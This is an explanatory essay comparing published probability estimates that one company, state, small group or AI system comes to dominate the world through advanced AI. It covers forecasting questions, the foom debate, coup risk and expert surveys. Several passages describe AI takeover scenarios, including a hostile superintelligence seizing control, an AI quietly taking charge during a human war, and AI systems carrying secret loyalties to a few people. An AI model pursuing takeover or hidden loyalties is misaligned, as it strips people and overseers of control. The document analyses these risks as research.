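# How likely is it that one company or country dominates through AI? The published estimates and what they measure

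## What is being estimated

Advanced AI could let one company, one country, a small group of people or an AI system itself gain power that nobody else can contest. Researchers, forecasting sites, scenario writers and designers of strategy games have estimated how likely this is, and many of their estimates look incompatible.

Two of the published estimates come from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. In November 2025, its users gave a 33% chance of "yes" on the question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)?* (2023). In June 2026, Metaculus users gave only a 5% chance that one AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work).

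The forecasters were answering different questions. The singleton question resolves Yes only if a single AI system accounts for more than half of world output, according to the criteria quoted by Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Anyone could be running the system, and the forecast period starts when AI transforms the economy. The 5% estimate is about a company, and its period starts at AGI. One person could hold both estimates without contradiction.

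### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not involve conquest, since it could be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible in daily life, or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on everyone else, as well as a world dictatorship.

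It also doesn't have to meet the Metaculus criteria. A world republic could govern everyone without an AI system that produces 60% of world output, and such a system could exist while the great powers kept their armies and their independence.

A decisive strategic advantage concerns what an actor could do if it chose. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an actor's superiority, in technology and otherwise, that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races* starts from this wording. An actor can meet this definition without ever using its advantage. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale finds this too loose and also requires plausible political will, because a weapon that its owner would never fire, even in retaliation, can hardly be decisive. The same technology may then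 be decisive for one holder and useless to another. pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity, an outcome that a terrorist group might accept but a democracy would not.

The capability needed to dominate the world also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 but might not be today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, so an actor able to wreck civilisation might still have no means of ruling it.

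An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds dominant power after advanced AI arrives, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. Unipolar is a weaker claim than singleton, because a state can be far more powerful than all the others and still face rivals able to refuse its demands. The title of the Metaculus question omits that middle case.

Estimates usually count from the arrival of either AGI or transformative AI, which may come years apart. AGI has several definitions. Metaculus runs separate questions on the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one, and in 2026 the median dates were September 2027 and November 2030. Metaculus quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution, during which world economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year to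 about 1%. The singleton question sets the threshold at growth of 20–30% a year. On Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), the median date in November 2025 was February 2039.

AGI might also arrive without such a boom. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, Barnett asked Metaculus users whether growth would reach 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. Their aggregate forecast was 57%, which leaves a 43% chance that it would not. One reason is that people may not use AI for all the work it can do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the delay between building an AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

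Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A lead is the number of months by which the front-runner reaches a given capability before the next actor. How much a lead matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. A project with a two-month lead would finish a three-week takeoff before its rival began. If takeoff instead lasted 28 months, which is about the Metaculus median for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, the rival would start two months later and both would be in takeoff for the next 26 months.

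For this reason, pimpale thinks a decisive advantage is less likely in a slow takeoff, and expects today's language models to lead to a slow one "at best", taking months to years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a similar view in a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

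### Five events that people run together

An actor can have the best public model, build AGI first, hold a lead of some months, hold a decisive strategic advantage, or stay dominant for years. None of these guarantees the next, though people often assume it does.

A bet on which company will have the best public model will have a winner whether or not anyone is close to AGI. Some company had the best model at every point in 2025, but Metaculus' question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved No.

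The first company to build AGI may gain almost no lead. If a competitor built it a month later, having worked along the same lines or stolen the key ideas, the balance of power would hardly change. pimpale lists leaked secrets among the standard objections to the idea of a decisive advantage.

A lead of some months is not necessarily decisive. Mateusz describes one scenario in which the United States could be confident of defeating all of BRICS (the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China), but only with sizable losses, and another in which it bargains from strength but still has to compromise. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to get its way despite being far stronger than its opponents. The comparison is loose because the United States did not use nuclear weapons in any of those wars, and it may have failed more for lack of will than for lack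 of means.

The harder obstacle, to my eye as to pimpale's, would be unfair to pin on anyone's will: nuclear retaliation.

To have a decisive advantage, an attacker must be able to prevent its victim from retaliating, for instance by disabling every missile silo and submarine at once. New weapons also require physical experiments, industrial capacity and integration into existing forces, and a lead of a few months can run out before this work is done.

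The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is the standard example of a decisive advantage that did not lead to lasting dominance. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, writes that America could have struck first and won, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted in 1947, but accepted the Cold War instead. Commenters under Grace's post disagreed about whether the monopoly was decisive. One argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its stock of bombs and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If the reply is right, the monopoly was another large lead that was not decisive.

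Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead could keep it by using its technology to stop others from catching up, and that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

### Who might dominate

Most estimates concern one of four kinds of actor: a company, a state, a small group of people, or an AI system outside human control. An estimate can change severalfold depending on which of these it counts. For example, an imaginary forecaster might give 5% to a company, 10% to a state, 3% to a small group and 15% to an uncontrolled AI. Her estimate would then be 33% for any single actor, 18% for any human actor and 5% for a company. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the two Metaculus figures, so one forecaster could give both without changing her mind.

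Forecasters seem to separate building AGI from dominating with it. In 2026, Metaculus users gave an 87% chance that the first AGI would come from a group inside a for-profit corporation and 11% that it would come from a government project. Compared with the 5% for a dominant company, this suggests they expect a company to build AGI but not to dominate with it. Christiano gave one possible reason in 2014, that an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Economic and military dominance are also separate outcomes, since a company could achieve either without the other. In November 2025, the forecast for Aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, was 6%, the same as for the question on economic dominance.

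Writers on national strategy usually have states in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and treats the free world and China as the contenders in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*. But if a state wins, a smaller group within it may hold the power. Mateusz warns of a "ruling class" made up of the US government and its allied AI developers. Grace makes a similar distinction about 1945, arguing that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside the atomic bomb project would have struggled to do so.

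An AI takeover could be just as hard to classify. In a later comment under Grace's post, Daniel Kokotajlo described one that looks from outside like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and is somehow in charge by the end. For much of that war, an observer would think a state was winning.

### Conditions, and what to ask of a figure

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The 5% estimate for a dominant company is conditional on AGI having been developed. It is also conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction, which is the default assumption, unless otherwise stated, in the series it comes from, Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024).

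If humanity dies out in 600 of 1,000 futures in which someone builds AGI, 400 remain. If a company becomes dominant in 5% of those, or 20, the chance of a dominant company across all the futures with AGI is 2%. If humanity dies out in only 10, 990 remain, 5% of those is about 50, and the chance is still about 5%. People hold views at both ends of this range. The Metaculus staff member who announced the series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* put the probability of doom at around 60%, with no deadline, while Metaculus users gave a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI.

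Four questions help with any figure of this kind:

1. What event does it describe? "Dominates the economy", "could take over the world" and "has the best model" are different events, and the kind of actor is part of the event.
2. On what condition? An estimate may take for granted that someone has built AGI, that humanity survives or that humans stay in control.
3. By when? Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. With no date attached, that opinion is compatible with almost any probability for this century.
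4. Who answered, and how? The 33% comes from 59 volunteers. When Metaculus had 54 forecasters on the same question, the aggregate was 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%. Wording matters as well: Pfau guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus are ambiguous enough to shift his own probability by more than 10%.

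## Probabilities stated by individual researchers

Individuals' published estimates range from under 1% to 75%. The economist Robin Hanson gives a probability of under 1% that an AI suddenly outgrows everyone else and ends the world. The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis gives a 75% probability that an AI remains the only one of its kind until it is more powerful than any single government. A person could accept both estimates if she thought such an AI would probably not end the world.

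Other writers have given their opinions in words. "More likely than not," for example, could mean anything from 51% to 99%, so it can't be averaged with the numerical estimates.

### Bostrom's opinion on singletons

Bostrom gives no figure in his 2005 note, but he considers it "more likely true than not" that a singleton will eventually form. He bases this partly on history. People have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends with one agency at the top. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI would help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography might make a centrally controlled one harder to build. He also thinks support for a singleton could grow if nothing else can stop arms races and similar failures of coordination. A catastrophe could speed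 this up, as the two world wars sped up the creation of the League of Nations and the United Nations.

A breakthrough by a single AI project is only one of these routes. Someone who agreed with Bostrom could assign nearly all the probability to a slow political union in which no company or country ever dominates. The trend is also less certain than it sounds, since the break-up of the European empires in the twentieth century created dozens of new sovereign states.

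Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is mostly about the faster route, in which one AI races ahead. In a 2017 Overcoming Bias post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson complained that the book "basically just assumes the scenario" and that almost nobody was evaluating how likely it was.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and "foom"

Hanson had been arguing about that scenario for nearly a decade. In 2008 he debated it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the few people then writing about AI risk, on the blog they shared, and the posts later became a book. They debated again in 2011, when, according to the blog post *Tracing the steps*, Hanson asked whether a small nucleus would control all resources or the whole civilisation would take part in the change. Yudkowsky answered that a nucleus would take control, in the form of an AI that rewrites its own source code. They call this a local intelligence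 explosion, or "foom".

Hanson's 2017 post breaks the scenario into steps:

1. A small team runs one AI system, and both are tiny by world standards.
2. The team finds a big improvement in the system's architecture, and the system becomes much more capable.
3. Team and system together quickly find several related improvements. Alternatively, the system crosses a threshold of size beyond which its abilities grow out of proportion.
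4. Everyone else, including the other AI teams, improves much less in the meantime.
5. The system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at one key task, either stealing resources or innovating.
6. It uses this ability to gather resources until it is more powerful than everyone else put together.

All of this takes between hours and months. Hanson stresses that believing in foom requires more than thinking that machines will soon become far smarter than people and that a world full of smart machines will grow much faster than ours. All of that could happen to many competing teams at once. A local explosion differs from a general one at the fourth step.

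For years Hanson gave his odds only in words. In the 2017 post he recalled assigning foom "a much lower probability" than Yudkowsky did, but gave neither number. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said foom "wasn't a zero probability scenario" but thought that Yudkowsky and many others overestimated its probability.

In his introduction to *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an undated podcast transcript, Richard Hanania writes that Hanson thinks a fast AI takeoff is highly unlikely to end the world and puts the probability at less than 1%. This is Hanania's paraphrase. The estimate doesn't cover an AI that takes over quickly but keeps obeying its company, or a state that uses one to rule. It also excludes slow takeovers, although Hanson expects one. According to Hanania, he predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth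 and that its values will probably differ a lot from ours.

### The case for under 1%

Hanson starts from the observation that the world is very large and has grown fairly steadily. A single innovation usually makes a modest difference to one region or industry, and a single organisation is a small part of the whole. Foom requires a venture that hardly anyone has noticed to grow so fast that it takes over before others can react. For the world to end, the venture's priorities must also change radically along the way, from the ones its makers observed to something arbitrary. Hanson thinks each of these developments would be very surprising.

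He then argues that superintelligences already exist in the form of corporations, which are far more capable than any individual and can improve themselves. Yet no firm has taken over the world through self-improvement, and small organisations survive beside much larger ones. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep the large ones in check, and Hanson asks why these checks should stop working on organisations that include AI.

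His economic argument is that people already improve things with whatever helps, including using code to improve both code and warehouses. Investors put their money wherever improvement is cheapest, until a further dollar earns about the same return everywhere. The growth we see is therefore roughly the best that people can manage. For one project to improve far faster than that, it would have to find a much easier way of doing something very important, and others would have to miss it.

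In the 2019 interview, Hanson added evidence on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large jumps. If one research idea could be worth more than all the others together, its owner might leap ahead. Using citations as a measure, he finds the same pattern in every academic field, with the most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives also improved fairly smoothly, in records going back to about 1800. He concedes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but says it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. Citations are a weak measure here because they reflect which papers academics credit rather than how much machines improved.

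Hanania made the strongest objection to Hanson's view. He argued that human societies improve far faster than chimpanzee societies, so a being as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees might improve faster again by a similar factor. Hanson answered that intelligence already varies between firms and places, and that a fund that bought shares in the smartest companies wouldn't beat the market. But all of that variation is within the human range, so it can't show what would happen outside it.

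How much the historical record lowers the odds also depends on what one counts. Hanson's prior is very strong if an advanced AI is like a new firm, since people have founded millions of firms and none has taken over the world. The prior is quite weak if an advanced AI is like a new species, because the only species that became much smarter than all the others did take over.

The objection gives a reason to expect very fast improvement once AI passes human level, but that alone would not make one project dominant. Foom also requires the other teams to stay behind, which might happen because of secrecy or economies of scale. A leading AI project today is also far larger than the tiny venture in Hanson's first step, so part of his prior no longer applies. But governments and rivals could notice and oppose a large project much more easily.

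Given these points, I think "under 1%" is too confident an estimate of the chance that some AI project quickly becomes dominant, whatever it does with its power. Hanson's case is stronger for the narrower event that Hanania describes.

### Anthis's 75%

*My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis, 2021) gives probabilities for its author's beliefs on dozens of topics, and he has kept it up to date since. He assigns 75% to what he calls a unipolar AI takeoff, in which there is "only one superintelligence rather than multiple" for long enough that "it will become more powerful than any single government".

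He defines AGI as a single AI at least as smart as the average human on every measure, including physical movement. He defines a superintelligence as an AGI at least ten times smarter than the average human, and admits that "times" is vague. The statement has no deadline and isn't explicitly conditional on anyone building a superintelligence.

*There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, a play-money market on a statement by Anthis, stood at 64%. In the market's comments, Anthis explained that the statement is true if three events happen in this order: the first superintelligence is created, it becomes more powerful than any single government, and a second superintelligence is created.

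This test is much easier to meet than lasting dominance. Anthis would be right even if a rival finished its own superintelligence a few days after the first one overtook the strongest government. An AI stronger than any one government might still lose to several governments acting together. The test could also be met whether a company, a state or nobody controls the AI. The market's title describes a stronger outcome, in which the AI becomes a singleton.

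Another user of the site objected that superintelligences might specialise in different fields, so that none could do everything world control requires. Anthis replied that he counts only general systems as superintelligences, since otherwise some existing AIs would qualify, but he agreed that specialisation affects the odds.

He doesn't argue for the beliefs on his list, so the only reasons available are in the changelog. He raised his probability for this belief from 65% to 70% in February 2023 and to 75% in November 2024, each time citing "generally shortening AI timelines". Between 2022 and March 2026, he moved his median date for AGI from 2062 to 2032. He kept the probability at 75% when he made the last of those changes, from 2036 to 2032.

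Anthis doesn't say why an earlier AGI should make a single winner more likely. The argument that fits best starts with how much computing power AGI might need. In March 2026 he wrote that people now seemed more likely to cobble AGI together from weaker techniques and more computing power, so that the first one might need over 1% of humanity's computing power to run at human speed. Few projects could obtain that much. If AGI arrives soon, rivals have had less time to build the same capacity and governments less time to prepare. The leader then uses its AGI to build a superintelligence before anyone else has an AGI, and could then keep its rivals from catching up, as Bostrom described.

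The best reply draws on one reason Anthis gave for shortening his timeline in 2023, an "arms race"-style dynamic between Microsoft and Google. A race brings AGI closer, but it also keeps a competitor close behind the leader. The same news should have pushed his two estimates in opposite directions, unless he thought the effect of speed outweighed the effect of close competition.

To see what the 75% requires, suppose the leader has five serious rivals, each with the same independent chance of building a superintelligence before the leader's has outgrown every government. A 75% chance that all five fail means each has only about a 5.6% chance of success, because 0.944 to the fifth power is about 0.75. The rivals' chances aren't really independent, since they hire from the same pool of people and read the same papers, so each could have a somewhat higher chance, but the leader would still need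 to be well ahead of all of them.

He also gives 70% to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the debate as it stood in 2021, which should help rivals, and 77% to less than a year between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, which should help the leader. But the changelog records a drop in March 2026 from 77% to 67% for *at least* a year. Either "less than" or "at least" must be a mistake. The difference matters because a long gap would give second place time to catch up.

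For these reasons, Anthis's 75% is hard to use as an estimate of the probability of world domination, though it may be reasonable for a brief monopoly. He calls his answers tentative and says he isn't an expert on most of the topics.

### Davidson on coups

Tom Davidson, who studies seizures of power at Forethought, a research centre in Oxford, gives a figure for people seizing power within one country. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. They could use an AI workforce loyal only to them, AI systems with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

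In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025; transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*), the host, Gus Docker, asked Davidson about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Davidson guessed "10% or something" and said he was thinking of the United States. He would have said around 2% based on existing political trends, ignoring AI. It isn't quite clear whether the 10% includes that 2%, but the difference hardly matters for a guess this rough.

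Docker then asked about a five-year period, and Davidson gave no number. He thought there was a risk in that time only because AI might automate AI research. In the scenario he sketched, AI research is automated within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI within four, and democratic backsliding, political capture or a robot army follows in the fifth.

He gave 10% partly because he expected AI to keep improving quickly, and partly because of American politics in 2025. He saw no interest in regulating AI companies, and a president who was successfully using legal strategies to expand his power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave older reasons. Military coups are historically common when people can get away with them, and democracy has been the exception. Countries have needed healthy, empowered citizens to compete, but may stop needing them once AI does the work.

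A coup in the United States would not by itself give anyone control of the world. When Docker raised this, Davidson described two possibilities. In one, the United States remains a democracy but is not much stronger than other countries, China becomes a permanent AI-backed dictatorship a few years later, and the two compete or strike deals. In the other, the United States is far ahead and installs its own representatives abroad, for instance by selling India AI systems that secretly serve American interests. One country would then dominate without a coup in the United States. Davidson put no probability on either possibility. The 10% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability that one country dominates.

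Scott Alexander takes coups less seriously. In his list of opinions on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that he can't come up with a coherent scenario for a corporate coup. The chief executive would have to conspire with some of the alignment team and the security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital director getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He finds a government coup scarier, though he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and stop it.

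The two disagree most about secret loyalties in AI systems. If a handful of people can plant one without their colleagues noticing, the conspiracy can be small and Alexander's hospital is a poor comparison. Davidson said in 2025 that he knew of no outside organisation checking AI systems for secret loyalties. To find out how hard they are to plant undetected, he proposed tests in which one team tries to plant one and another tries to detect it, with different amounts of access to the training data and code. The results would be better evidence than either man's intuition.

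Alexander's most relevant estimate is a conditional 30%. He defines a point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If the first AIs past that point don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. He sees a 20% chance that those AIs will want to eliminate humanity, so the 30% applies to the remaining 80%, or 24% overall.

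That 24% covers partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, and a nuclear war or engineered pandemic on the way to superintelligence. He gives no separate figure for the regime. He thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine, and argues that a secure dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be brutal. A dictator could therefore rule the world without curtailing human potential as the researcher defines it, so the probability that one actor dominates could be higher than 24%.

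Some of Davidson's colleagues have expressed similar concerns without giving probabilities. Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, wants to stop any single country from becoming hegemonic after AGI, because even a democracy "could well become autocratic" once it no longer needs human labour. Rose Hadshar, also interviewed by 80,000 Hours, expects AI to make some people extremely rich, but perhaps across a whole sector rather than in one company, which would concentrate power without making one company dominant.

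### How people arrive at these numbers

Most of these figures were given in passing. Davidson was answering a question on a podcast, and Docker chose the 30-year period. Hanson's figure appears in one sentence of someone else's introduction. Anthis words every belief on his list to have a probability of at least 50%, so a person with the opposite view would have to list the opposite statement.

Alexander's probability of doom is probably a few points above 20% if there is no international pause on AI, and a few points below 20% once he allows for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20%, and admits that he may be attached to the number because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

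*Tracing the steps* gives a 20% chance that a local intelligence explosion leads to AI takeover, a 10% chance that takeover leads to doom, and about a 0.1% chance of doom overall, which implies a remaining factor of about 5%. A commenter on the post objected that if one explosion can happen, so can several. With five independent explosions at 20% each, the chance of at least one takeover would be 67%. Independence is doubtful, because the first explosion may prevent or change the later ones, but the post's calculation doesn't account for more than one explosion.

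The people who publish such numbers are also a self-selected group. Hanania recalls an argument from one of Hanson's essays that people who decided AI risk wasn't a big problem moved on, while those who found it alarming kept writing, so readers hear mostly from the second group. There are so few public doubters that the same ones keep reappearing. Hanson, for example, has argued with Yudkowsky, AI Impacts and Hanania, and *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* was meant as a sequel to the 2008 exchange.

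The choice of respondents could shift the numbers a lot, though it's hard to tell how much it does. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong track records, gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 170, though they are for catastrophe rather than dominance. At those estimates, a panel of 20 concerned people and two sceptics would average about 18%, and a panel of two concerned people and 20 sceptics about 2%.

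Among these researchers, only Anthis has a dated series of revisions to a dominance estimate. Hanson has been sceptical since 2008, but he first expressed his view in words and later gave a number, so it is impossible to tell whether his odds changed.

In the table, the numbers come first and the opinions in words follow.

| Person | Date | Event | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis | November 2024, unchanged in March 2026 | One superintelligence outgrows every single government before a second exists | None stated | 75% |
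| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | Human potential permanently curtailed, by a regime or otherwise | The first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity | 30% |
| Author of *Tracing the steps* | Undated | AI takeover | A local intelligence explosion has happened | 20%, as quoted by a commenter |
| Tom Davidson, The Cognitive Revolution | July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | None stated | About 10% |
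| Robin Hanson, paraphrased by Hanania | Undated | A fast AI takeoff ends the world | None stated | Under 1% |
| Bostrom | 2005 | Earth-originating life eventually forms a singleton | None stated | In words: "more likely true than not" |
| Robin Hanson, Overcoming Bias | 2017 | Local intelligence explosion | None stated | In words: "much lower" than Yudkowsky's |
| Will MacAskill, Forethought | Undated | A democratic country becomes autocratic | AGI has removed the need for human labour | In words: "could well" |

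## Surveys of AI researchers and policy experts

Individual statements like Hanson's and Anthis's can't show how common a view is. A survey that asks a large group the same question could, but most surveys in this area have asked about something close to dominance rather than dominance itself.

The survey figure closest to a probability of domination comes from 2020. Researchers in AI safety and governance supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved) and estimated how likely it was that a single world-dominating AI had caused it. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5%. Other surveys report how many respondents hold a given opinion, the ratings they gave on a scale, or how much harm they think concentrated power might do.

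### Counting opinions

Emerj, a research company that covers AI in business, asked 32 AI researchers with PhDs whether AI would unite or fragment. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* defines a united world as one where a single AI, or a group of AIs acting as a single agent, directs world affairs, and a fragmented world as one with many separate AIs that have competing goals or different jobs. About 58% of respondents expected fragmentation, 21% expected unification, and 21% said neither or both.

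These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent had thought fragmentation 51% likely, Emerj could have reported that 100% expected it. The groups are also small. Probably only 24 of the 32 people gave a usable answer, since no whole number out of 32 rounds to 58%, but 14 out of 24 does, and 5 out of 24 rounds to 21%. That would mean five people expected unification.

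The most common reason for expecting fragmentation was competition. James Hughes thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one from Google or Russia. Hanson, also a respondent, said that global coordination is too hard for AIs to achieve easily. Roger Schank expected AIs to remain specialists, since most knowledge about horse racing doesn't help in running a business. By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy expected AIs to converge on the best algorithms and shared data, and Eyal Amir expected small companies to fail and a winner-takes-all data hub to remain.

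Only Amir's answer looks much like dominance by a company. Yampolskiy's unified AI might belong to nobody in particular. Fragmentation doesn't rule out dominance, because one company could own thousands of separate AIs, or one AI could defeat its rivals without merging with them. Hughes's reason for expecting the Chinese and American systems to stay separate leaves open whether one of them would win.

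Emerj also compared these answers with the respondents' views on how AI would surpass humans. Nobody who expected a gradual "intelligence creep" predicted unification. That fits the argument that a slow takeoff gives rivals time to keep up, though five people are too few to confirm it.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a larger survey in 2026 and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June. Brandt and Segal, who report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, asked how widely the ability to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, would spread by 2035. Of the respondents, 46% expected it to stay concentrated in two or three actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

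The majority depends on the respondents' ages. CFR emailed its own members and a network of foreign-policy institutes, and 41% of the respondents who gave their age were 65 or older. Only 32% of that group expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. About 57% of everyone aged 35 to 64 expected it, so a younger membership would probably have produced the opposite majority. Age may be a proxy for something else, such as how closely people follow AI.

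### Why a score is not a probability

The CFR respondents answered on a slider from 0, meaning two or three actors could build frontier AI, to 100, meaning dozens could do so independently. Brandt and Segal then counted the respondents on each side of the midpoint.

Suppose two experts both leave the slider at 30. One is almost certain that about ten actors will be able to build frontier AI. The other sees a 70% chance of two or three actors and a 30% chance of dozens, and settles on 30 as a compromise. The first expert gives almost no chance to the outcome the second considers most likely, so nobody could work out either expert's probability from the score.

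Probabilities can also be checked against outcomes. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of a hundred events, about thirty of them should happen. A slider set to 30 can't be checked this way because it describes a degree of concentration, not the chance of an event.

An average of the scores would be misleading, because they cluster towards both ends of the scale. Only 10% of respondents chose a score between 40 and 60. If half had chosen 20 and half 80, the average would have been 50, which nobody chose. Brandt and Segal suggest that these clusters may reflect disagreement about whether AI will keep improving with scale, or different ideas of what counts as diffusion. Readers also have to check which end of the scale means concentration, because the slider put it at 0, but Brandt and Segal interpret a median of 67 for the 35–49 age group as leaning towards concentration.

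An expert could choose 0, the concentrated end of the slider, without expecting dominance, if they foresaw one American company and one Chinese company, each able to resist the other. An expert who expected a single company to monopolise frontier AI would also have had to choose 0. The 46% therefore includes both people who expect a lasting rivalry and people who expect one winner, in unknown proportions.

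Asking about each outcome separately avoids the compromise scores but doesn't necessarily produce probabilities. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) collected ratings of 47 possible features of a future with advanced AI. The three worked at the US government's National Intelligence University. They received 79 surveys on how likely each feature was and 42 on how much it would affect security and stability.

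Three of the features concerned how widely advanced AI would spread. In one version of the questionnaire, "widely distributed" meant that people develop and share it openly, "moderate" meant that several large companies keep pace with each other, and "concentrated" meant that one organisation has a significant lead. The paper calls these outcomes decentralized, multipolar and centralized. Their average likelihood scores were 49, 66 and 38.

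Respondents seem to have rated how plausible each answer sounded, rather than its probability. These scores add up to 153, which alone might be harmless because the outcomes could overlap and the instructions told respondents to judge each one independently. But respondents also rated three dates for the arrival of advanced AI: within 20 years (42), in 20 to 40 years (66), and after more than 40 years (43). Only one of those can be right, so the probabilities couldn't add up to more than 100%, but the scores add up to 151.

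Kilian and colleagues also treat the numbers as scores. To rate a future with two features, they average the likelihood scores of the two. AGI scored 51 and a competitive takeoff scored 55, so a future with both scores 53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both together could be no higher than 51%. Averaging is a reasonable way to sort scenarios into groups, which was the purpose of the study, and Kilian and colleagues state explicitly that they are not making predictions.

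The likelihood scores are more useful as a ranking than as probabilities. Dividing the score for centralized AI, 38, by the total of 153 gives 25%, but treating that as a probability assumes that the three outcomes never overlap, that they cover every possibility, and that a score twice as high reflects twice the belief. Respondents considered a single leading organisation the least likely of the three outcomes and the most disruptive, with an impact score of 75, against 56 for multipolar and 40 for decentralized. They gave likelihood scores of 63 to technology giants consolidating control and 67 to an arms race between countries, so on the whole they seem to have expected a handful of very powerful rivals.

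Even this ranking warrants some caution. Kilian and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. They had recruited respondents at AI companies and universities and on internet forums. Respondents with only a basic knowledge of AI safety gave erratic ratings. In a forum comment, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said he was learning what not to do.

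### A probability that presupposes a catastrophe

Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) report the results of a survey in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and received 75 responses (56%). They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios, with a sixth option for anything else. Two of the scenarios come from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*.

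| Scenario | What happens | Does one actor end up dominant? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination | Yes, an AI |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Several AIs, which training has accidentally taught to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence | Not necessarily: several AIs could share power or fight over it |
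| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some influence | No |
| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Only if one side wins and survives |
| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately misuse AI | Possibly: a permanent dictatorship could qualify, but so could an engineered plague |

Only the "Superintelligence" scenario requires a single winner, and its wording is close to Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. War and misuse could also leave one actor in charge, but Clarke and colleagues didn't ask how likely that was.

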